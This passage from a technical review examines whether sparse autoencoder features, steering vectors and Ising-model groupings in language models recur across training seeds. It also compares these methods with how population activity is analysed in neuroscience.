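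Allowing more features to be active at once also makes TopK dictionaries less stable. In Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found that 64 percent of features had matches in both of two other runs when 64 could be active, but only 3 percent did when 256 could be. With 256, most features had almost stopped firing, but even among those that still fired regularly, only about 16 percent were stable.

Longer training does not eliminate unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but then leveled off at about 8 percent. The share of stable features was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

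They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features nearly disappeared, so the high stability in the trained network depends on something the network learned, not just on the text or the autoencoder. Automatic descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly at predicting when those features were active, so a high-scoring description is weak evidence that a feature will recur.

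### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the importance of stable and unstable features by masking them, or setting their activations to zero. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. To compensate, they masked four unstable features for every stable one, which removes about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones.

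Masking the unstable features still barely changed the reconstruction, while masking far fewer stable features damaged it much more. The researchers then replaced GPT-2's activations with the masked reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted the next token. The loss again depended mostly on the stable features. The comparison accounts for how often features are active but not for how strongly they activate, and stable features more often have very large activations.

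Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often refer to spelling, such as words containing "cran", while those of stable features more often refer to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4 and 32 percent, respectively.

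Researchers who want lasting labels could therefore keep the features that recur across dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal dictionary and contained fewer unstable features. Some of its features drifted toward less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction a little.

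### Is the shared subspace low-dimensional?

The main geometric claim in this study is that unstable features lie in "reproducible lower-rank subspaces", even though the individual features do not recur. Gerasimov and colleagues tested it in three steps:

1. They collected the directions of the unstable features in run A and found the r perpendicular directions that capture as much of their total squared length as possible.
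2. They projected the unstable features of run B onto the subspace spanned by these r directions, and calculated the share of squared length that remained.
3. They compared this with the share captured by the best r directions for run B itself.

The two shares were close, so a subspace fitted to one run described the unstable features of another run almost as well as the subspace that fit those features best.

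To measure how many dimensions the features occupy, they used the effective rank. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of feature directions, and pᵢ is σᵢ divided by their sum, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). It equals m when m singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The comparison used equally large sets of features:

| Features | Effective rank, share of 768 dimensions | Number of dimensions |
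|---|---|---|
| Reappear in at most 1% of runs | 59% | 451 |
| Reappear in at most 5% of runs | 65% | 498 |
| Reappear in at least 95% of runs | 81% | 621 |
| Reappear in at least 99% of runs | 80% | 617 |

The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but 450 to 500 dimensions is more than "low-dimensional" usually means. Chance agreement is also high at this size. A random subspace of 451 dimensions would retain, on average, 59 percent of the squared length of any set of features. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the cross-run result for GPT-2 only with the within-run result, and report a random baseline only for a synthetic example. Their test is therefore more informative at small r, where chance agreement is low.

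Even at small r, other baselines besides random subspaces are relevant. All 96 dictionaries describe the same activation vectors, so their features may share leading directions only because the activations vary most along those directions. One could check this by testing how well the principal components of the activations, or the stable features of run A, describe the unstable features of run B.

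A classifier provides better evidence that unstable features have a region of their own. Gerasimov and colleagues trained it to recognize unstable features from their directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was about 0.7. The score was almost as high on other runs. If 10 percent of features are unstable, labeling every feature unstable would score only 0.18.

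The failure to match also suggests that this region has many dimensions. GPT-2's dictionaries have about 1,600 unstable features each. If these were random directions in the same ten-dimensional space, each would have about 13 matches with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in any other run, so almost none would count as unstable.

The synthetic example has the same difficulty. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions: 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each input is the sum of eight features. In separately trained dictionaries, the 80 general features reappeared nearly every time, but the 20 in the plane did so only about 25 percent of the time. The subspaces learned for those 20 were still clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces.

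Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that dictionaries can recover a shared subspace without recovering the features in it. But different choices of direction within the plane can't fully explain the 25 percent. Two directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 if the angle between them is at most about 46 degrees, so one random direction in a plane matches another about 25 percent of the time. If a second dictionary had 20 random directions in that plane, the chance of at least one match would be 99.7 percent. The learned dictionaries must therefore have had very few features in the plane, or features that pointed largely out of it.

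Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbors in the dictionary were more stable. If we pick one stable and one unstable feature at random, the stable one has the closer neighbors about 82 percent of the time. They had expected crowded features to be the least stable, since a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose directions. The result is another problem for the idea that features fail to recur because they can rotate within a shared region.

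Most of the matches were genuine, even though crowded features might have more chances of a lucky match. The activations of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best matches. Rotation within a shared subspace may still explain some unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it need not explain all of them.

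### Matching directions and matching effects

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features has the same effect in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer, recorded the change in the network's output, and then did the same with the feature's match from another dictionary run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

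Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

A formula in the paper shows why a cosine of 0.7 is a weak criterion. Let c be the cosine between two features' directions, ρ the cosine between their activations across inputs, and s the ratio of their overall activation sizes. At the layer where Li removes the features, the relative squared difference between their contributions is

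1 + s² − 2scρ.

If c is 0.7, this is at least 0.51, even when both features are active on the same inputs in the same proportions. It falls below 0.25 only if the product cρ is at least 0.87. A feature can therefore count as stable in GPT-2 even though its counterparts would change the layer in substantially different ways.

### Using a dictionary in a retrained network

Everything so far in this section concerns repeated dictionary runs on one fixed network. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. McCann trained a dictionary on the first copy and applied it to the activations of the others, both directly and after orthogonal Procrustes alignment. The results below are ranges over positions in the residual stream:

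| Measure | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations in two networks | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

A negative explained variance means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. A single rotation for each pair of networks fixed this, and McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

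However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features agree. In a control on a much smaller transformer that checks brackets, the dictionary explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It explained only slightly more, 98 to 99 percent, for rotated activations from other copies of that transformer. Good reconstruction after rotation therefore mainly shows that the covariance of the activity recurs up to a rotation.

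The correlations measure how well individual features were recovered, and they were recovered only partly. The same dictionary was used for both networks, so dictionary instability can't be the reason. The overall geometry of the activity was thus much more reproducible than the activations of individual features, though explained variance and correlation are not on the same scale.

McCann also argues that the rotations are uniformly random. Their eigenvalues look like those of random rotations, but eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of axes, so they can't reveal a preference for the native axes. In a separate test, the rotations were no closer to a reordering of the coordinates than random rotations would be. That makes a strong preference unlikely, but does not rule out the small one that de Varda and colleagues measured.

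Before any alignment, the best matches between features in dictionaries trained on different copies had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers, which fits poorly with random rotations. Random rotations should have reduced the average to about 0.2, and they left no matches at 0.7 in Lim and colleagues' test. One possible explanation is that the dictionaries all started from the same random weights and many features moved little during training, which would be the same problem as in Gemma Scope.

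Dictionaries can also stop working during a single training run. McCann applied one dictionary to two checkpoints of the first network, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. Its explained variance was 0.91 on one checkpoint and −0.86 on the other, where it rose to 0.73 after rotation. This is only one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that a dictionary can need realigning even between checkpoints of the same run.

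Another approach is to build a single dictionary for several networks. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes adapters that translate the activations of different language models into a shared space, where one TopK dictionary of 32,768 features is used for all of them. The dictionary trained with four models also worked on a fifth, OLMo, without retraining, leaving about 11 percent of the variance unexplained.

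The features were partly consistent across these models. For 590 candidate features, the researchers compared the lists of inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap (the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.57, which for two lists of 100 inputs means about 73 in common. This shows that different models can use a common set of features, but not that separate dictionaries would find the same set.

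### Using a steering vector in a retrained network

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behavior. They can make one, for example, by subtracting the average activation for negative sentences from the average for positive sentences. This method doesn't use a dictionary, so steering vectors provide a separate test of whether directions keep their meaning after retraining.

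McCann made three such vectors in the first copy of Pythia-70m, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other copies. They shifted the predictions there 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the first copy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the divergence measures only the size of a change, so the result does not show that a vector for positive sentiment made the text negative. The vectors may simply have disrupted the other copies.

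Some copies of the small bracket-checking transformers shared the same frozen input and output weights. Among these copies, a vector for bracket nesting depth taken from one had almost exactly the same effect in the others, while a second vector needed about four times the strength. Sharing the output weights, which act on the final activations, seems to keep some directions the same across copies.

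The post accompanying McCann's work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, recommends rotating steering vectors into alignment before using them, but lists the expected improvement among its untested predictions. The rotation may work better for some vectors than for others, because Procrustes alignment mostly fits the directions in which activity varies most. A vector along a direction with little variation could still point the wrong way after alignment.

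## Ising models fitted to the features of language models

Single features often change between dictionary runs, but a group of features might describe something that stays the same. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues look for such groups with the Ising model from the retina studies, using features of a sparse autoencoder in place of nerve cells. For each token, a feature counts as on (+1) if its activation is above zero and off (−1) otherwise.

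The collective modes in this section are groups of features or attention heads with strong couplings in a fitted Ising model. The last part also uses the Ising model's metastable states.

### Features on a curve

Bhalla and colleagues studied the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates, at layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature outside, and plotted the activation vectors along their leading principal components. The days of the week formed a circle, and the years formed a helix. When the researchers moved the activations along such a shape, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses the shape.

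A sparse autoencoder has to describe these curved shapes with straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways it could do so, each with its own pattern of couplings:

| Regime | Features used | Active at any one point | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the shape has dimensions | All of them | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many, each covering its own stretch | One or very few | Mostly negative |
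| Dilution | Many, with redundant overlaps | Several neighbors | Mixed |

If the week is shattered, for example, each day might have its own feature, and the Monday and Thursday features would almost never be active together. To classify a group, the researchers count its features and average the signs of all its couplings. The average is near +1 for capture, near −1 for shattering and in between for dilution.

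The signs also depend on how often the text mentions the concept. Suppose two features cover a concept between them. On tokens that involve the concept, both are active 4 percent of the time, and otherwise exactly one is, equally often. On all other tokens, both are silent. The two-cell formula then gives these couplings, in the −1/+1 convention:

| Share of tokens that involve the concept | Coupling |
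|---|---|
| 50% | −0.44 |
| 10% | +0.11 |
| 1% | +0.71 |

The features behave identically in all three cases. When the concept is rare, though, one active feature is strong evidence that the concept is present, so the other feature is more likely to be active too. A model of the whole dictionary can correct for this if other features indicate that the concept is present. Even so, couplings from two networks are comparable only if both networks process the same text.

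### A test with 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made six versions each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), scaled all 48 to equal size, and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one random point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million inputs, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at a time.

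To measure capture, they picked the few features whose directions best fit a shape and checked how much of that shape's contribution these features could rebuild alone. The score was highest with about four active features. Capture requires all of a shape's features to be active at once, but four of these shapes together span 10 or 11 dimensions on average, so four active features can't include a full set for each. Most shapes therefore can't have met this requirement, even at the highest score.

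The Ising model was more successful. Bhalla and colleagues fitted it to the on/off patterns, then used a standard algorithm to divide the features into groups with strong positive or negative couplings. The groups matched the true shapes, most clearly with about 8 to 16 active features, and the activity of each group reproduced the corresponding shape.

This is good evidence that couplings can reveal which features belong together, but the task is easier here than in a real language model. The 48 shapes need roughly 126 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 128 available. They also appear independently, whereas concepts in real text often occur together.

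### Groups in Llama

For Llama, the researchers compared five ways to measure whether two features belong together. They took three features each for colors, days and temperature, and looked for high similarity within each concept and low similarity between concepts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Among the two clearest |
| Probability that one feature is active given that the other is | Among the two clearest |
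| Pointwise mutual information (how much more often two features are active together than by chance) | Less clear |
| Correlation between activations | Failed |
| Cosine between decoder directions | Failed |

The researchers compared the methods on only nine features and judged the result from a plot. This comparison gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to simple conditional probabilities, which are far easier to compute. It makes more sense that decoder directions failed, because features that cover opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

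They then searched a dictionary of 32,768 features without specifying any concepts. The method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, which they already knew about, and a new group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. These examples show that the method can suggest interesting groups, but not how many of its groups are meaningful.

Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. Many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the couplings, and the quality of the groups is limited by how well the features cover the shape. In Llama, reconstructing a shape took many more features than it has dimensions, so they place current sparse autoencoders in the dilution regime, where they say couplings give the least distinct groups.

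### Do different tilings explain unstable features?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that features change between runs because different sets of features can cover the same shape equally well, just as four directions at right angles can cover a circle at any rotation. But this probably explains only some of the instability.

With four features evenly spaced around a circle, the worst mismatch between two runs is a turn of 45 degrees, so each feature still has a match with a cosine of at least 0.71. With eight, the cosine is at least 0.92, so every feature would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 in both cases. Even random directions usually have a match when many of them share only a few dimensions, which was also the problem with GPT-2's unstable features. The explanation therefore works best for shapes that span many dimensions or have few features, but the shapes in Llama have many features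 in few dimensions.

The researchers compared dictionaries from different types of autoencoder. The decoder directions agreed only weakly, and so did the activations on random text. But on inputs from a single shape, such as the days of the week, the activations agreed strongly. This supports the idea that the shape is more reproducible than the features. However, the strong agreement is partly inevitable, because any two accurate dictionaries must reflect the few ways in which these inputs differ. Repeating the comparison with dictionaries that differ only in seed would test the idea more directly.

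### Attention heads and ablation

A strongly coupled group does not necessarily do anything important. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested this by removing groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on.

Xu's method had four steps:

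1. For each of 2,000 inputs, record the largest weight that each head gives to any single token. Count the head as on if this is above the head's own median, so that every head is on half of the time.
2. Fit the Ising model by pseudolikelihood, which replaces one large fit with a separate logistic regression for each head. The regression predicts whether the head is on from the states of all the others.
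3. Divide the heads into groups with strong couplings, and choose one group for testing.
4. Set the output of that group to zero, and compare the damage with that from removing five random groups of the same size.

The table shows how the model's loss changed, along with the score it gave to the correct next token. A higher loss and a lower score both indicate damage.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in score | Verdict |
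|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | −1.57 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | −0.64 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −4.88 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −3.00 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −1.52 | Fail |

Four of the five groups passed, one of them weakly. The group that failed was in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Removing this group lowered the loss, and lowered it even more on inputs that Xu had not used to find the group. Xu writes that no measure worsened on the inputs used to find it, but the score for the correct token fell by 1.52 on those inputs.

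The four passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Xu used existing labels for the heads to choose the most promising group in each test, so we don't know how a typical group would do. With only five random groups for comparison, a chosen group has a one-in-six chance of ranking as the most damaging by luck. In the two natural-text tests that passed, the chosen heads were all in the first two to four layers, while the random heads could come from anywhere in the network, so the chosen groups may have ranked first only because early heads matter more.

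Xu also found that the groups depended heavily on the text. Groups from artificial and natural text in the same model agreed at 0.15 or less, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the two models without experts, mutual information matched the known types of head about twice as well as the Ising couplings did.

Simpler statistics can also find groups of neurons that matter to a model's predictions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, linked MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were important for the same predictions unusually often. One group of six neurons favors words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing those six changed most such predictions substantially. Keeping only those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important for more than 20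 percent of all prompts, left most of the predictions nearly intact, although the same layers contain 86,016 neurons. Across 10 million new prompts, the groups could account for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3 percent of cases. The study covers a single trained model, so it does not show whether a retrained Llama would have the same groups.

### One best fit, with exceptions

Fitting an Ising model has an advantage over training a sparse autoencoder, which can reach a different solution from every seed. The log-likelihood per sample is

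L = Σᵢ hᵢmᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼcᵢⱼ − ln Z,

where mᵢ and cᵢⱼ are the measured averages. As *Inverse statistical problems* (2017) shows, the slope of L along each parameter is the measured average minus the model's average. The matrix of second derivatives is minus the Fisher information matrix, which is a covariance matrix and so never has negative eigenvalues. L therefore has no separate peaks where a fit could get stuck. If no combination of the matched quantities is constant, L has at most one maximum, and two fits to the same data should agree.

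However, the maximum can lie at infinity. If two features are never active together in the data, their best coupling is minus infinity, and shattering produces many such pairs. TopK autoencoders have a more general problem, because the number of active features is normally the same for every input, which only infinite couplings can reproduce. This is less of a problem for BatchTopK, the type that Bhalla and colleagues used for their search in Llama, because it fixes only the average number of active features. Researchers avoid infinite values by adding a penalty on large couplings, but the result then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

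Large dictionaries can also have more couplings than samples. A full model of 32,768 features would have about 537 million couplings, more than the 500 million tokens used to train the dictionary. *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition* (2025) states that pseudolikelihood has no unique solution when there are fewer samples than couplings. A penalty can make the solution unique here too. With enough data, pseudolikelihood gives the same answer as the full likelihood, according to *Inverse Ising inference using all the data* (2011).

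Many of these couplings may be unnecessary. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) fitted the same kind of regression to each of the 1,485 cells in the mouse hippocampus recording, adding the most informative inputs one at a time. For a typical cell, 214 inputs were enough to predict its correlations with all the others.

Even when the fit is unique, the groups may not be, because the algorithms that divide units into groups can give different answers from different random starts. Two dictionary runs also produce different features, so their Ising models describe different variables. Fitting the model directly to MLP neurons would be a simpler way to compare network runs.

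### Thresholds tie the model to the units

In a Gaussian model, rotating the axes rotates the coupling matrix but leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, since these come from the variances of the principal components. This is not true of an Ising model, because its on/off variables depend on which axes are used to define the units.

Suppose two units take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and a unit counts as on when its activity is above 0.5. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the patterns:

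| Original activity | Original pattern | Activity after rotation | Pattern after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | on, on | (1.41, 0) | on, off |
| (1, −1) | on, off | (0, −1.41) | off, off |
| (−1, 1) | off, on | (0, 1.41) | off, on |
| (−1, −1) | off, off | (−1.41, 0) | off, off |

The distances between inputs are the same in both versions, so linear CKA between them would be 1. But the original units are independent, with a coupling of zero and an entropy of 2 bits, while the rotated units are never on together, so their coupling is minus infinity and their entropy is 1.5 bits. Two networks could therefore have the same geometry and very different Ising models.

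This dependence can also be useful. If training reproduces something special about the unit axes, an Ising model might detect it, but principal components can't.

Renumbering the units, by contrast, only reorders the rows and columns of J. Researchers can therefore compare several quantities between networks without matching any units:

- the entropy of the model
- the probability of each number of active units
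- the eigenvalues of J
- the number of metastable states

Agreement on these would still be weak evidence of a shared organization, because Carcamo and Lynn found that models of summed activity had nearly the same fitted parameters for very different mouse recordings.

A stronger comparison is between how the two networks group their input tokens. Each network's fitted model assigns every token to a metastable state, so we can check whether two tokens that share a state in one network also share one in the other. Both networks must be run on the same text, but their units don't need to be matched.

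### No comparison across seeds so far

No published study appears to compare fitted Ising models across separately trained networks. Two studies compare related descriptions between language models, and neither suggests that the descriptions will necessarily agree.

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly attention heads' activity is correlated in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Both models have 144 heads in the same arrangement and received the same text. In both, heads in the same layer were strongly correlated, but the detailed patterns of correlation were very different. Since the models differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, the comparison doesn't show how much these patterns would change if only the random seed differed.

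Liu, Ning and colleagues (*FNF*, 2026) used independent component analysis, which separates activity into statistically independent parts, to find 64 groups of units in each model. For each pair of models, they looked for the group in one whose activity rose and fell most closely with that of a group in the other. The rank correlation was 0.95 between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which share a starting point. Models from different families lacked such consistent matches. Each correlation is the best of 4,096 pairs of groups, so it could be high even if most groups did not match.

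### A direct test

A direct test could use existing models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine released versions of Pythia-14M that were trained from different seeds, with 154 checkpoints each. The test would have five steps:

1. Run the same text through every network and record the MLP neurons of one layer. Set each neuron's threshold so that all neurons are on for the same share of tokens. Differences between the models then come from how neurons fire together and not from how often they fire.
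2. Draw many random groups of 100 neurons from each network and fit an Ising model to each group. Every model then has 4,950 couplings, and all should use the same tokens and the same penalty.
3. Check each model on documents that the fit did not use. *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain* (2018) found no overfitting in pairwise models of up to 50 neurons this way, but a more detailed model did overfit. If the Ising model does not predict new text better than a model with independent neurons, its states are not worth comparing.
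4. Compare the entropies, the eigenvalues and the way the metastable states group the tokens.
5. Match single neurons across the same networks, using the same text.

If the pairwise model fails for groups of this size, as it began to do in the retina, researchers can add a term for the number of active units. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025) describes such a model for simulated neurons and electrode recordings.

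The scores for states and neurons are on different scales, so comparing them requires a chance level and an upper limit for each. Shuffling the tokens in one network gives the chance level. For the states, the upper limit is the agreement between two non-overlapping groups of neurons from the same network. For single neurons, it is a correlation of 1, because a fixed network responds identically when it reads the same text again. Researchers can then express each score as a fraction of the distance from its chance level to its upper limit.

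Two further baselines would show where any agreement across seeds comes from. In the first, researchers randomly rotate each network's activity before applying the thresholds, then refit the models. If the states agree just as well, the networks' shared geometry is enough to explain the agreement, without the neurons' own axes. In the second, they use only the leading principal components of the same neurons to sort the tokens into as many groups as there are Ising states. The Ising model would be worth the extra work only if its states agreed across seeds better than these groups.

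## Where the comparison with brain recordings fails

Neuroscientists describe populations of neurons with a few quantities partly because they can record only some of the cells, for a limited time, and the same stimulus produces a different response each time. Researchers who study artificial networks can record every unit, run as many inputs as they like and set any activation to an exact value. A method borrowed from neuroscience may therefore solve a problem that artificial networks don't have, or give a result that means something different in them.

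### Missing cells and missing inputs

Researchers used projection models for the mouse hippocampus because data were scarce. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small has even more pairs of neurons than that recording, about 4.7 million, but Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations on 100 million tokens and could have run more. Neighboring tokens are correlated, and fitting so many couplings would take a lot of computing, but nobody has to compress the layer for lack of data, so if a few projections describe it well, that is a finding about the network.

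Small samples can also make activity look simpler than it is. A common measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio, γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the i-th principal component. It equals D when D components have the same variance and the rest have none. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for the value measured from Q cells and P stimuli, when both are large and none of them dominates:

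1/γ_measured ≈ 1/γ + 1/P + 1/Q.

With 100 cells and 200 stimuli, the usual estimate gives about 29 dimensions for a population that has 50. Chun and colleagues developed a corrected estimate and tested it on recordings from the visual areas of mice, monkeys and humans. When they discarded cells or images, the usual estimate fell, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant.

Recording every unit solves only half of this problem, because the inputs are still a sample. Chun and colleagues ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through Llama 3 and recorded 4,096 units. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate of dimensionality was much too low, and correcting for the number of units made almost no difference. Two models trained from different seeds and tested on 48 sentences would both appear to have fewer than 48 dimensions, whatever they had learned.

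Missing cells are also a problem for Ising models, as Meshulam and colleagues found with scattered cells in the hippocampus. Neurons in an MLP layer have no neighborhoods, so a random group of 100 resembles such a scattered sample, which weakens the direct test suggested above. Researchers could check for this problem by enlarging the groups until they cover the whole layer, which is rarely possible in a brain.

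### Noise and the choice of inputs

Two nerve cells can be correlated because their average responses to different stimuli rise and fall together (signal correlation), or because their responses to one stimulus vary together from trial to trial (noise correlation). *State-dependent geometry of population activity in rat auditory cortex* pictures 36 clouds of 100 points, one cloud per stimulus and one point per trial. Signal correlations come from the positions of the clouds' centers and noise correlations from their shapes. The total covariance is the sum of two parts:

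Cov(r) = Cov(average response to each stimulus) + average of Cov(r | stimulus).

In a trained network, the input usually determines the activations exactly, so repeating an input produces no variation in the response. A coupling between two artificial units therefore reflects only how they respond to the chosen inputs, while a coupling between two nerve cells may reflect shared fluctuations unrelated to the stimulus.

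Changing those inputs can change the leading mode. Suppose one unit outputs 2 for computer code and 0 for prose, and another outputs 1 for questions and 0 for everything else. Half of the inputs are questions in each of these mixes:

| Inputs | Variance of code unit | Variance of question unit | Covariance | Leading component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% code, equally often questions as prose is | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | Code unit |
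| 1% code, equally often questions as prose is | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 | Question unit |
| 50% code, all questions; no questions in prose | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Both units, weighted 2 to 1 |

The network is identical in all three rows, but the Ising coupling between the units is zero in the first two and infinite in the third.

This also happens in large language models. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla movie reviews, each labeled once as positive and once as negative. The first principal component of the difference in activations between the two versions predicted the review's true sentiment well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the first component separated the two words instead, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Adding the opinion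 of a character called Alice had a similar effect, and the model's weights were the same throughout.

Brain activity depends on the stimuli too. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* compares responses to movies of gratings, natural scenes and noise. The ranking of the movies by response dimensionality stayed the same over a wide range of neuron counts.

If two networks read the same text, the text alone can make their modes similar, so comparisons across seeds need controls with untrained networks. But shared inputs don't guarantee shared modes. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied very wide or deep image classifiers in which one component explained most of the variance in many successive layers. This component differed greatly between seeds. It came from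 a small group of test images, which had, for example, blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another.

Leaving out the 10 percent of images with the largest projections removed the effect in all three runs of one classifier, and in one of those runs leaving out 1 percent was enough. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks that lacked such a component and performed no worse on new images. The largest component can therefore be an accident of one training run, although large components seemed to recur in the smaller classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues studied. Comparing seeds on several mixes of inputs, with and without the most extreme inputs, would help distinguish these cases.

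### Spikes and thresholds

On/off models suit nerve cells because the cells communicate through discrete, identical pulses (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024, *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*). Researchers still have to decide what counts as "active", such as a single spike in a short window or steady firing over a longer one. In the hippocampus recording, they also had to convert a continuous brightness signal into on and off states.

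Deciding when a unit counts as on is more arbitrary in artificial networks than in brain recordings. Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU units, but GELU units and residual-stream coordinates have no obvious equivalent. The threshold also affects the coupling between units. Suppose the activities of two units follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Their Ising coupling, in the 0/1 convention, is 1.39 if each unit counts as on above its median, but 2.47 if each counts as on only in its top 2 percent.

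Using the same rule for every seed makes the comparison fair, but the agreement between seeds may still depend on that rule, as well as on the choice of axes discussed in the previous section. An on/off model also treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one a hundred times larger, even though the next layer receives the actual value.

### Three kinds of repeat

The brain studies repeat their measurements in ways that differ from retraining a network:

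| Repeat | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Same animal, another day | Most cells and connections | Learning, drift and which cells the electrodes pick up |
| Another animal | Species, rough anatomy and, in these studies, the task | All cells, genes and experience |
| Another seed | Design, training data and training method | Starting weights and usually the order of the data |

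Recording from the same animal on another day is most like examining a later checkpoint of the same training run, so a mode that lasts for years in one monkey might still be missing from a network trained in a separate run.

Comparing two animals is more like comparing two seeds, but it isn't clear which comparison is easier. Two animals have had different experiences, while networks trained from different seeds usually learn from exactly the same data. However, animals share an anatomy that gives their cells rough common coordinates.

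In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) compared functional MRI responses of people who had seen the same photographs. They detected about ten shared dimensions when they matched the brains by anatomy alone, and more than a hundred after rotating one person's activity to match another's. Units in an MLP layer have no anatomical position, so networks trained from two different seeds may need alignment before they show even the first ten.

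### Is the activity low-dimensional?

The result in human visual cortex also suggests that shared structure need not be low-dimensional. Each person saw about 10,000 photographs, most of them more than once. Gauthaman and colleagues compared responses from different showings, so that noise would cancel out on average. They fitted the rotations on some photographs and measured the shared variance on others. The shared variance fell to zero on average when they shuffled the photographs, so the alignment did not create it.

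Within one person, the variance followed a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, with no clear point where the signal ended. Between people, they could follow it for slightly more than two orders of magnitude, partly because only 766 photographs were suitable for that comparison. For each rank k, they measured agreement with

r_k = Σ_k(X, Y) / √(Σ_k(X, X) Σ_k(Y, Y)),

where Σ_k(X, Y) is the variance that persons X and Y share at that rank, and the other two terms are the reliable variance within each person. Agreement was high over many ranks, although responses specific to one person became gradually more important at higher ranks.

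Each fMRI measurement averages over many neurons, so the study can't show whether single neurons match, but it does show that a description can be reproducible even when it has many dimensions. Gauthaman and colleagues point out that scores such as CKA can miss shared structure at the higher ranks. The same rank-by-rank curve would be easier to compute for two networks trained from different seeds, because each stimulus would only have to be presented once.

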